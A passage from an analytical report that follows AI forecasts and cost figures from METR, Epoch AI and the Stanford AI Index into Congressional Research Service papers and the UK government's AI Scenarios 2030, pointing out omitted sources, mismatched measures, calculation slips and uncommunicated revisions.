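People still write these papers. POST and the Commons Library use AI only to help with tasks such as finding information or refining drafts. CRS has tested AI on bill summaries to reduce a backlog, but its director told a House committee in June that less than 3% of the results met its standards (FedScoop, 2026).

### Forecasts in two pages

The table compares how forecasts appear in three CRS In Focus papers and in a much longer document, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The sample is small and all the short papers come from one service, so it does not show how POST, the Commons Library or the EPRS treat such figures.

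| Document | Figures from METR or Epoch AI | Source named for forecasts | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS on AI chips, September 2023 | None | Gartner, a market research firm | No |
| CRS on AI investment, August 2026 | None | "One investment manager", "another investment firm"; names only in the links | No |
| CRS on data centres, updated November 2026 | None | None for the main spending forecast | No |
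| AI Scenarios 2030, June 2026 | At least nine | METR and Epoch AI | No |

The forecasts in the Congressional Research Service (CRS) papers are about money, and those with an identifiable source come from financial and market research firms. The papers contain no figures from METR or Epoch AI. In *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the CRS specialist Eva Su reports one estimate that companies will spend an additional $7.5 trillion on AI worldwide from 2026 through 2030, and another of $7.6 trillion from 2026 through 2031. Her links lead directly to the forecasters, the investment manager PIMCO and the bank Goldman Sachs.

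The second total covers one more year than the first, so the two agree less closely than they appear to. The first averages $1.5 trillion a year and the second less than $1.3 trillion. Su calls the second estimate a "baseline", which implies that Goldman Sachs also considered other cases, but Su gives no figures for them. The missing names also matter, because a bank can earn fees from financing the construction it forecasts, which a reader might want to take into account.

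Su also writes that, as of July 2026, AI "had not reached its projected long-term capacity". This is the closest thing in the paper to a forecast of AI progress, but Su doesn't explain what "capacity" means or who projected it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, by Ling Zhu, gives a third total. It says the five largest cloud providers "were expected to commit" about $4.6 trillion to AI between 2022 and 2030, but doesn't say who expected this. The three totals cover different companies and years, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who copied only the dollar amounts into a speech would have no way of knowing that.

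Zhu documents the paper's map of large data-centre projects much better. In about 70 words of notes under the map, Zhu names the two researchers who compiled the data, dates their work to 18 June 2026, describes how they found the projects, and warns that the result is "illustrative rather than comprehensive". The AI Index similarly has careful source lines under its charts but few caveats in its highlights. Authors seem to document data more thoroughly when they chart it than when they put a number in a sentence.

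### Does brevity explain the omissions?

Within a two-page limit, Su covers the investment boom, its risks to financial stability, several proposals for sharing AI companies' profits, and examples of state ownership in three countries. Adding a caveat would mean cutting something that a member of Congress might need more. A confidence interval is also little use to readers who don't know what it covers, and explaining METR's method properly would take much of a page.

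This justifies leaving out methods but is a poor reason to leave out names. "PIMCO estimates" is two words shorter than "One investment manager estimates". Manpreet Singh's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Congressional Research Service paper in the same format, includes "According to forecasts from Gartner" before a projection that revenue from AI chips might rise from $44 billion in 2022 to $120 billion in 2027. Adding "in 2023" would have taken two more words. Su may have withheld the names to avoid seeming to endorse a company, which would be understandable in a nonpartisan service. But anyone who clicks on the links sees the names, so the practice mostly affects people who read the paper in print or receive a quoted sentence.

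Including a range makes a summary slightly longer. For METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, "(95% interval 5 to 66 hours)" adds six words. Even readers who don't know how METR calculated the interval would learn from it that the estimate is very rough.

*AI Scenarios 2030* omits ranges even though it runs to dozens of pages, which is partial evidence that lack of space is not the main reason for omitting them.

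### AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science advises ministers and departments, not Parliament. It published the scenarios on 15 June 2026 with the UK's science and technology department and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. The scenarios replace a set the office developed in 2023.

For that first set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five "critical uncertainties", such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. Each could end at one of two extremes by 2030, which gives 32 combinations. The office removed the combinations that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

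In 2026 the office kept this framework but rewrote the evidence and the stories. After comments from reviewers, it separated job losses from adoption, because many people can use AI without many losing their jobs. Each of the five new scenarios has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six uncertainties. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off until AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

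The experts contributed mainly on matters that forecasting groups don't measure, such as public trust, international cooperation and what happens to displaced workers. Officials from 13 departments and agencies took part in workshops. The office also thanks 16 outside experts for review or advice. One of them, Hamish Hobbs, is first author of the OECD's 2030 scenarios, which the office also cites, so the two sets of scenarios are not fully independent. None of the 16 is listed as working for METR or Epoch AI, although data from those two groups are an important part of the evidence. By contrast, the reviewers of Scharre's report for CNAS included people who had produced the data, and the report kept the intervals.

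Data from the forecasting groups appear in the introduction and in an annex of evidence:

| Figure in AI Scenarios 2030 | Reference | Period stated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours | METR's results page | March 2024 to February 2026 |
| Length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 7 months | Kwa and colleagues; METR, 2025 | None |
| Training compute grows by more than 400% a year | Epoch AI, 2024 | Since 2010 |
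| Performance of leading chip clusters doubles every 10 months, for a rise of up to 20 times | Epoch AI's cluster database | Since 2020; projection to 2028 |
| Training datasets grow 2.7 times a year; public text may run out | Epoch AI, 2025 | Before 2030 for the text |
| Open-weight models follow closed ones by about 3 months | Epoch AI, 2025 | "Currently" |
| Largest training runs will cost over $1 billion | Epoch AI, 2025 | By 2027 |

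All these references cite the forecasting groups directly rather than through another intermediary, which is better sourcing than in many think-tank reports. The office also presents the first figure with some care. It states the success rate and both dates, and warns that the measure is specific to certain tasks and doesn't imply the same autonomy on others. It uses METR's corrected estimate rather than the original.

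But it leaves out the wide interval. In March, almost three months before the scenarios appeared, METR (2026) had also shown in a post on its modelling assumptions how much the estimate depends on a few tasks. Excluding the tasks whose text is public lowers the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

### Figures that don't fit together

The first two rows of the table give very different impressions of the speed of progress. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, which works out to one doubling every three months rather than every seven.

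The growth rates differ because they cover different periods. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The annex's seven months is the long-run average, while the two endpoints in the introduction reflect the fastest recent growth. Both are defensible, but the annex doesn't state its period, and the choice greatly affects planning. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every seven months would give about 106 hours by the end of 2027, or less than three working weeks, while doubling every three months would give more than 1,900 hours, or about a working year.

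The figure for training compute is probably a slip. A quantity that grows by 400% a year becomes five times as large. But according to the title of the Epoch AI article that the Government Office for Science quotes, compute doubles roughly every six months, so it quadruples each year, an increase of 300%. Someone may have turned a factor of slightly more than four into "more than 400%". The OECD avoided the problem by writing "more than quadrupled". Over four years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 625, compared with 256 for fourfold growth.

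The projection for chip clusters doesn't follow from the trend next to it either. The office writes that clusters could be up to 20 times more powerful than today's by 2028, "in line with" doubling every ten months. At that rate, they would double three times between June 2026 and the end of 2028, an eightfold increase. Perhaps "today" means the middle of 2025, when an earlier author made the calculation. A faster trend could also explain the figure. Four days before the scenarios came out, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, capacity would grow almost 20-fold by the end of 2028. But that trend is for a different measure over a shorter period, and the office cites the cluster database.

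The high-adoption scenarios assume that developers will keep finding ways to train models with less compute. The office cites "Epoch AI, 2026f" among its sources for this trend, but the reference list only goes up to 2026e.

None of this invalidates the scenarios, because they were not calculated from the figures. The office calls METR's data one of many sources and says its high-capability scenarios are "not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark". It gives no probabilities, and it says several times that the scenarios are not predictions and that the real future will combine elements of several. These warnings are clear and prominent, but they apply to the scenarios for 2030. They do not cover the growth of training compute since 2010, which is a claim about the past that readers have no reason to treat as hypothetical.

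### A shared baseline

In the foreword, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes the scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across departments. If the education and transport ministries test their plans against the same scenarios, the Treasury can compare the results. Departments with little AI expertise also don't have to assemble their own evidence, and the office can correct a mistake in one place.

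A mistake in a shared baseline carries over into every plan that uses it. If departments chose their own sources, some would probably overestimate compute growth and others underestimate it, and the disagreement might prompt someone to check. With one baseline, they would all repeat "more than 400%" and nobody would notice a conflict.

When the office updates its scenarios, departments also have to update the plans they based on the old ones. The office developed its first scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Departments used them widely in the meantime. One of the first scenarios, AI on a Knife Edge, had a safety score of 4. Its successor, Take-Off, has a 1, partly because the office merged the old scenario with another. A department that tested a policy against AI on a Knife Edge therefore assumed a much safer world than the one in Take-Off, and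 would have to repeat the test to find out whether the policy still works. The annex that lists such changes wrongly gives Slow Burn's new score for access to AI as 2, while the scenario itself has a 3.

Departments also adapt the baseline, as the office encourages them to. In a case study included in the document, the Department of Health and Social Care describes making its own version. It assumed high AI capability instead of treating it as uncertain, because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI. It kept only the three scenarios in which progress continues or accelerates, and extended each further into the future.

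This is a sensible choice for a stress test, since advanced AI would probably strain a health system more than a slowdown would. But the two scenarios in which progress slows were dropped the first time the set was passed on. Someone in the health service who sees only the department's version could conclude that the government expects rapid progress, which the Government Office for Science was careful not to claim. A plan to buy expensive AI systems, for instance, should also be tested against Slow Burn, in which the technology remains unreliable and many organisations restrict its use.

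The UK government can check some of this evidence itself because its AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, and that models complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time, up from about 10% in early 2024. These results support METR's finding of rapid growth, but they come from different tasks and don't show which of METR's doubling times to use. In January 2026, METR moved its tests to Inspect, software that AISI developed.

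### Advice that outsiders cannot see

These services provide more than published papers. CRS writes confidential memoranda for individual members of Congress, according to the legislative tracking site Legilist. It also gives Congress a list of analysts to contact about AI. The Commons Library answers questions from individual MPs. The Government Office for Science shares its scenarios through briefings and workshops as well as the report.

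Private advice could make up for some of the omissions. If a member asks where the $7.5 trillion comes from, the analyst will presumably name PIMCO, and an analyst with time to talk can explain why a forecast is uncertain. It could also make things worse if the analyst gives a single number from memory and the member writes it down without a source. CRS reports became public by law only in 2018, so for most of the service's history outsiders could not systematically check even the reports.

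## Provenance: following one cost estimate from its source to Congress

The $79 million in the CRS paper on DeepSeek is an estimate of the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has published no accounts for the project, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has indicated only that the cost exceeded $100 million. The estimate comes from a collaboration between Epoch AI and the AI Index. The version that reached Congress omitted the names of the people who made the estimate and, more importantly, the kind of cost they meant.

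### Two prices for one training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of a model's final training run in two ways. They prefer the *amortised* cost of hardware plus energy. A developer that buys chips can use them again afterwards, so this measure charges the run only for the value the chips lose while it lasts. The researchers assumed that chips lose value as newer ones offer more performance per dollar, at a rate that leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after a year. For each model they calculated

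$$\text{hardware cost} \approx \text{value per chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8{,}760} \times 0.32,$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation, and then added the electricity.

This gives $40 million for GPT-4, an estimate that readers can roughly retrace. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, about two years after the chips, Nvidia's A100s, became available. If the run took 95 days, in line with leaked reports, the hardware was worth about $455 million when training began and lost about $38 million of that value during training. Electricity brings the total to about $40 million.

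The second, simpler measure multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting such a chip from a cloud company. In a summary for Epoch AI's website, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the same researchers write that this method overestimates the cost of many frontier models, because their developers often own the hardware. On average, the rental estimates were about twice as high as those from the first measure.

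| Cost of GPT-4 | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $12 million to $160 million |
| Final run, cloud rental price | $79 million, as printed in the AI Index | None given |
| Purchase price of the hardware | $800 million | $400 million to $1.6 billion |

Each interval is the estimate multiplied by the range of relative error that Cottier and colleagues give for that type of estimate, which is 0.3 to 4 for amortised costs on Nvidia's chips. They give no such range for the rental cost of a single model, and their paper shows GPT-4's rental cost only as a point on a chart.

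Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year by the first measure and 2.5 by the second, so either works for someone interested only in growth. For individual models, the estimates can be checked against other evidence in only two cases. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, which is closer to the rental estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. The final run for BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, probably cost about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortised estimate of $0.8 million than to the rental estimate of $2 million. The rental measure is cruder in theory, but two cases are too few to dismiss it.

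### The version in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts GPT-4's training cost at around $79 million. The figure is based on cloud rental prices, according to the text beside the chart, and is adjusted for inflation, according to a footnote that doesn't name the base year. The line under the chart credits Epoch AI, and the text outlines how its team made the estimates. A careful reader of these two pages has nearly everything needed to use the number properly.

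The discussion that follows is less consistent about credit and calls the same numbers "AI Index estimates". That label is partly justified. Two of the paper's authors, Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, worked on the AI Index, which also gave the study a grant, and the rental estimates had appeared in the 2024 Index before the paper came out. For this figure, the Index is partly an intermediary and partly the original publisher.

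Another footnote refers readers to the paper for the methodology. Readers who check the $79 million there will find $40 million instead, and advice to use the amortised measure for frontier models wherever feasible. Stanford HAI doesn't explain why it kept the rental measure. It may have wanted figures comparable with the previous year's, or estimates for models whose hardware prices were unknown.

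The choice affects more than the size of the numbers. In December 2026, Epoch AI still listed GPT-4 at $40 million in its own table of amortised costs, and for some other models the gap between the two measures is much wider:

| Model | Rental price (AI Index 2025) | Amortised (Epoch AI) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $79 million | $40 million | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $170 million | $50 million | 3.4 |
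| Grok-2 | $107 million | $30 million | 3.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $192 million | $30 million | 6.4 |

Google's Gemini Ultra cost well over twice as much as GPT-4 by rental price, but a quarter less by amortised cost. Google designs its own chips, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost the company about $5,000 each, while the rental price is what outsiders pay to use them. An official who wants to know which company spent more on its flagship model can therefore get either answer from the same group of researchers.

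### The comparison with DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service paper dated 1 July 2025, the analyst Laurie Harris reports that DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at less than $5.6 million. Harris adds in brackets that GPT-4's training costs "have been estimated at around $79 million", but doesn't say in that sentence who made the estimate or how cost was measured. The link goes to the AI Index's whole research chapter, where the figure is on page 43. Harris links to an Epoch AI article elsewhere in the paper, but on a different subject.

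Most readers will divide one number by the other and get about 14. That ratio is meaningful only because both numbers measure the same thing. DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which is essentially the method behind the $79 million. Cottier and colleagues consider the amortised figure the better estimate of GPT-4's cost, but it would have been the wrong one to compare with DeepSeek's.

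| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio | Same measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $79 million, rental | $5.6 million, rental | 14 | Yes |
| $40 million, amortised | about $3 million, amortised | 13 | Yes |
| $800 million, purchase | about $80 million, purchase | 10 | Yes |
| $40 million, amortised | $5.6 million, rental | 7 | No |
| $79 million, rental | about $80 million, purchase | 1 | No |
| $800 million, purchase | $5.6 million, rental | 143 | No |

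DeepSeek's amortised and purchase costs in the table are rough calculations. Both assume that each of its 2,048 chips cost $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, and the amortised cost also uses Cottier and colleagues' formula. A different chip price would shift the second and third ratios somewhat, but GPT-4 cost very roughly ten to fifteen times as much as DeepSeek on any measure applied to both models. Using a different measure for each model can give a very different ratio.

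Harris rightly reports that some analysts question the comparison. They argue that the $5.6 million covers only chip rental and leaves out costs such as buying the chips, which would come to tens of millions of dollars. The same objection applies to the $79 million for GPT-4, but readers of the CRS paper can't know that. The caveat can therefore make the comparison worse, because readers can apply it to only one of the two figures. A member of Congress who took it seriously might raise DeepSeek's cost to $80 million, leave GPT-4's unchanged, and conclude that the two models cost about the same. Stanford HAI has a similar footnote, which warns that salaries, capital spending and research would raise DeepSeek's true cost. GPT-4's figure excludes those too, but Stanford HAI states on the next page what the figure measures.

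The difference matters for questions the CRS paper goes on to raise, including whether AI needs such large infrastructure investments and whether export controls have pushed Chinese developers towards cheaper methods. Both questions look urgent if the ratio is 14, but there seems to be little to explain if it is 1.

The cost comparison also uses an older model, a problem that better sourcing alone would not have solved. Harris compares V3's benchmark scores with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, but its cost with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training more than two years before V3 came out. Part of the ratio therefore reflects general progress in hardware and methods. The same page of the AI Index lists a closer contemporary, Llama 3.1 405B, at $170 million, which would have given a ratio of 30.

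### The 280-fold fall in prices

Nobody miscopied a number in the GPT-4 case, but a second figure from the same edition of the AI Index did pick up an error. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues cites the Index for a 280-fold fall in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The Index credits its price data to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and to Epoch AI, which worked with Stanford on the calculation.

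The data are in a table that Epoch AI published with its own price analysis. The table lists models that matched GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at successively lower prices. It starts with GPT-3.5 on 30 November 2022, at $20 per million tokens, and ends with Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B on 3 October 2024, at $0.07. That is a 286-fold fall, so the Index's "more than 280-fold" is correct. But Stanford HAI gives the period as "approximately 18 months", and the two dates are 22 months apart.

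Four months may seem trivial, but price falls compound. The annual rate is

$$286^{12/22} \approx 22 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 286^{12/18} \approx 43,$$

so the slip almost doubles it.

The starting point matters even more. By 6 March 2023, OpenAI was selling GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored slightly higher, for $2, a tenfold drop in about three months. From there, the price fell 29-fold in 19 months, or by a factor of about 8 a year. Perhaps someone at Stanford measured the price drop from November 2022 but counted the months from March 2023, though nothing in the Index confirms this. Epoch AI fitted a trend through all the prices instead of relying on the two endpoints. Its fitted price falls from about $10 to $0.06 over the period, or by a factor of roughly 16 a year.

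Stanford repeated the 18-month figure in its web summary, *AI Index 2025*. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* repeated it too, and also said that the price of "high-end" models had plummeted. By late 2024, a model at GPT-3.5's level was far from high-end, and the best models still cost several dollars per million tokens or more. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* corrected the period to "about two years". The writer presumably checked the dates, which the Index prints in the same sentence as the error.

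The Index also includes Epoch AI's broader finding that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. It leaves out Epoch AI's warning that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an academic study of the same trend, cites Epoch AI directly but rounds the range to 10 to 1,000, which is harmless unless later papers round it again.

Officials who look for price trends in OECD publications may be puzzled to find two very different figures. The OECD calculated that its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which means prices roughly halved each year. The 280-fold figure implies a far faster decline. They can both be right, because the 280-fold figure tracks the cheapest way to match one old model, while the index covers the whole market. The OECD credits Artificial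 Analysis for the data and its own author for the calculation, so a reader can at least start to work out why the figures differ.

### What studies of citation have found

Researchers have examined citation chains most closely in medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the claim that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also accumulates in and damages the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease. He mapped 242 papers on the claim and the 675 citations between them. Authors mostly cited the early studies that supported the claim and neglected those that weakened it. Many papers without their own data repeated it, which made the support look much broader than it was. Some hypotheses came to be treated as fact only because later authors cited them that way. Greenberg found the same distortions in applications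 for public research grants.

AI figures resemble this in that the AI Index, the OECD, CRS and the press can all repeat a number without adding evidence for it. But nobody in the GPT-4 chain presented a hypothesis as fact, since Harris kept both "estimated" and "around". Nor did anyone suppress contrary evidence. The $40 million figure doesn't refute the $79 million one because the two measure different things.

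Other researchers have measured how often authors misreport what they cite. Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge (2015) pooled 28 studies that checked statements in medical articles against their cited sources. About 25% of the statements contained an error, and about 12% a serious one, such as a claim the source did not support. In a larger review ten years later, Jergas and Baethge estimated the rates at about 17% and 8%.

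If each relay of an AI figure had an independent 17% chance of introducing an error, a figure relayed three times would have a $1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%$ chance of picking up at least one. The rate for policy documents could well be different, and errors can be corrected on the way, as PYMNTS showed. Studies of this kind would also miss the problem in the CRS paper. Harris's sentence matches the AI Index, which gives $79 million for GPT-4, so a reviewer who compared the two would have passed it, even though it omits information readers need for the comparison it suggests.

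### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to name the original source and the measure in the sentence, as in "Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training cost at $79 million in cloud rental prices." This is two words longer than what CRS printed, and the link could still go to the AI Index.

Citing the original instead of the intermediary is risky. If Harris had cited Cottier and colleagues for the $79 million, a reader who checked would have found $40 million and concluded that CRS had made a mistake. Authors also copy references from one another without opening them. In *Read Before You Cite!*, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury (2003) used the recurrence of identical misprints in reference lists to estimate that only about a fifth of authors had read the original. Their method is open to doubt, because someone can read a paper and still copy the reference to it. But requiring officials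 to always cite the original would surely produce more references to papers the author hasn't read. Naming both documents shows where the author found the number and where it came from.

Formal standards for citing data go further. The Joint Declaration of Data Citation Principles, which the research network FORCE11 published in 2014, calls for citations that credit a dataset's creators, give it a permanent identifier and specify the version or part used. A year later, the Research Data Alliance recommended that the hosts of changing datasets keep dated versions and assign an identifier to each cited extract. Both standards would have prevented references like the OECD's "accessed on 2025". They would help less with GPT-4's cost, because even a citation of the right version can leave readers unsure which kind of cost a column contains. Both also depend on hosts maintaining old versions, which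 is a lot to ask of a small non-profit.

*Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025), from Our World in Data, is a more practical model. Our World in Data, which publishes charts on global problems, uses Cottier and colleagues' amortised estimates and names the measure in the title. Its short credit line reads "Epoch AI (2024) – with minor processing by Our World in Data". When its staff have changed the source data more substantially, they write "major" instead of "minor", so readers can tell that a figure may be derived. The page also has a full citation listing all the authors it credits, the date on which staff retrieved the data (6 June 2024) and a link to the code that processed them. An archived copy from 25 September 2025 has its own address, so people can cite the page as it was that day. A think tank or research service could easily adopt the credit line, which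 adds only a few words to each chart.

Such labels record where data came from but don't guarantee that the description is right. On the archived page, the text under the title describes the figures as "the cost of developing the AI system", although they cover only the final training run. In the metadata for a version dated 22 October 2025, Our World in Data explains this limitation and the treatment of depreciation in plain language but keeps that phrase. For GPT-4, the two costs differ by at least $50 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortised cost of hardware over the model's whole development at $90 million, excluding researchers' pay.

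## Revisions: what happens when the source changes a published figure

Even a correctly attributed figure can change after an intermediary publishes it. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported that the number of notable AI models fell 42%, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. The 2026 edition gave 119 and 98 for the same two years, a drop of 18%. Epoch AI, which supplies the counts, had changed its database between the two editions.

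A source may revise a figure because records arrived late, because it found a mistake, because it changed the definition of what it counts, or because it changed its estimation method. Anyone who has already used the old figure needs to know the reason. If the source corrected a mistake, nobody should repeat the old figure. If records arrived late, the old figure was incomplete but reasonable for its date. If the definition changed, both figures can be right, but comparing them would be an error. If the method changed, the new figure is a second estimate of the same thing, usually but not always a better one. Many revisions have several of these causes, and sources don't always explain which ones.

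### The decline in notable models

Both editions of the AI Index chart notable models by access type, meaning whether the public can download a model, use it online or not use it at all. The table compares the yearly totals.

| Year of release | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | 168 | 166 | −2 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
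| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |
| 2025 | – | 95 | – |

Late additions probably explain much of the growth for 2024. Epoch AI's *Database updates* describes near-daily additions, including older models that the curators have only now judged notable. Citation counts also take years to build up, and Epoch AI refreshes them every month, so a model can qualify long after its release even if the rules don't change.

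But the count for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, which additions alone can't explain. In a footnote in both editions, Stanford HAI warns that the counts "might not exactly match those published in last year's report" and gives additions as the only reason.

Stanford HAI also warns that some models have no access type, which can distort the totals in these charts. Missing access types don't fully explain the changes either, because Google's total for 2014 to 2024 fell in a different chart. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted 187 notable Google models for those years. The 2026 edition has 191 for 2014 to 2025, including 12 from 2025, which leaves 179 for the earlier period.

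Epoch AI's changelog doesn't mention any removals. The best guess is that Epoch AI changed the definition. In its older database guide, it set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no criterion for training cost. By June 2026, it had raised the threshold to 5,000 and added a cost criterion. The higher threshold would mostly remove older models, and the cost criterion would mostly add recent ones, which roughly matches the table.

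This is still a guess, because Epoch AI's documentation doesn't date the change, and it may not have happened between the two snapshots. The curators could also have merged several versions of the same model. The older guide had a more useful edit history. One entry records that staff reviewed the notability column in October 2023 to look for models they had missed. A similar entry for 2025 might have settled the question.

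New definitions also take time to reach readers. Our World in Data downloaded the data on notable models on 11 June 2026, but its *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) still described these models in late July as having more than 1,000 citations. By late November, the description in Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) gave no citation threshold and included training cost. For some months, readers may therefore have seen models chosen by one rule alongside a description of a different rule.

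#### What Stanford HAI made of it

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI treated the decline as real. It said the exact cause was difficult to pinpoint, but suggested larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new modelling approaches as possible causes. It added that Epoch AI might overlook models from countries that get less coverage. It did not suggest that many 2024 models were not in the database yet.

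This is surprising because the same chapter is careful about delays in other data. Its charts of AI publications stop at 2023, since it can take until the middle of a year to capture everything from the year before. It says its list of the most-cited papers may change as citations accumulate, and a footnote says that academic models can take years to gain recognition. If the staff had also stopped the model counts at 2023, they would have had no decline to explain. The decline from 2023 to 2024 has since shrunk by more than half, from 44 models in the first edition to 21 in the second.

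In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI again reports a decline, this time from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but gives no causes. The difference is far too small to rely on. Stanford HAI took this snapshot on 12 February, 43 days after the end of the year, and the previous one on 17 March, 76 days after, so there was even less time to add models to the latest count.

Insurers have a similar problem with claims that arrive late, and they estimate the final number from the way earlier years grew. If the count for 2025 grows as much by the next edition as the count for 2024 did, and the count for 2024 grows as much as the one for 2023 did, the new figures will be

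$$95 \times \frac{98}{61} \approx 153 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 98 \times \frac{119}{105} \approx 111.$$

The 3% decline would then become a 37% increase. This forecast is weak because it relies on a single past revision. Some of that revision may also come from the cost criterion, which presumably already applies to the 2025 models. But nobody can tell from the 2026 edition whether developers released more or fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

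The comparison between countries is even more misleading, because China's output appears to double between editions when it may have fallen. The 2025 edition lists 15 notable Chinese models for 2024, and the 2026 edition lists 30 for 2025. But Stanford HAI writes in the 2026 edition that the number of new models declined in all major geographic areas. If that is right, the revised count for China in 2024 must be at least 31, more than twice the number printed a year earlier, and the apparent doubling comes entirely from the revision. The statement could be wrong, and the chart's labels can't confirm it because they give only the values for 2025.

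A short label marking incomplete counts would help. Our World in Data's chart of the same data labels the 2026 figures as incomplete and gives the date of the last update. It has no such label for 2025, although a year's count can stay incomplete well after December. Stanford HAI's March 2025 snapshot, taken eleven weeks after 2024 ended, was missing more than a third of the 2024 models in the later count.

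### METR's new tasks and its correction

METR documents its revisions much better. On 29 January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates with a larger set of tasks and different testing software. It published the old and new results side by side, including these:

| Estimate | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
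| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | +0.4% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, leaving 102 of the 228 tasks in the new set unchanged. It removed or altered tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or models could get a good score without doing the work. So the revision included some corrections as well as a change of method.

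To measure the new software's effect, METR ran the old tasks on both systems with five models. For OpenAI's o3, the new software alone lowered the horizon from 94 to 78 minutes. But o3's horizon in version 1.1 is 121 minutes, so the changes to the tasks must have raised it by more than the software lowered it. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes overall.

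The estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up, which makes the trend since 2023 steeper. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid, which slightly understates the change, because a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165 means 26% more doublings a year. Horizons grow by a factor of 6.9 a year rather than 4.6.

The new doubling time is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance because, as METR points out, that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and many of the tasks are the same. METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revision partly reflects a small change in what METR is estimating, not just a better measurement.

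The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months after the revision, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and none from before 2023. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. The first part of the new trend line therefore uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

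Rounding also makes the figure look more stable than it is. The March 2025 paper put the doubling time at 207 days, or 6.8 months. METR's January post gives 196 days, or 6.4 months, which would normally round to six, but METR still writes "7 months".

#### The March correction

On 3 March, METR fixed a mistake in its program that fits a curve to each model's results. The program had included a penalty for steep curves, so success rates seemed to fall more gradually with task length than they really did. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, which makes the horizon too long. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

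Readers can reasonably keep using version 1.0 figures if they name the version, but not the 14.5-hour figure, which came from a mistake. METR explained the mistake in a post later that month, giving the formula and the effect on each model. METR also tested whether other choices in its analysis mattered as much.

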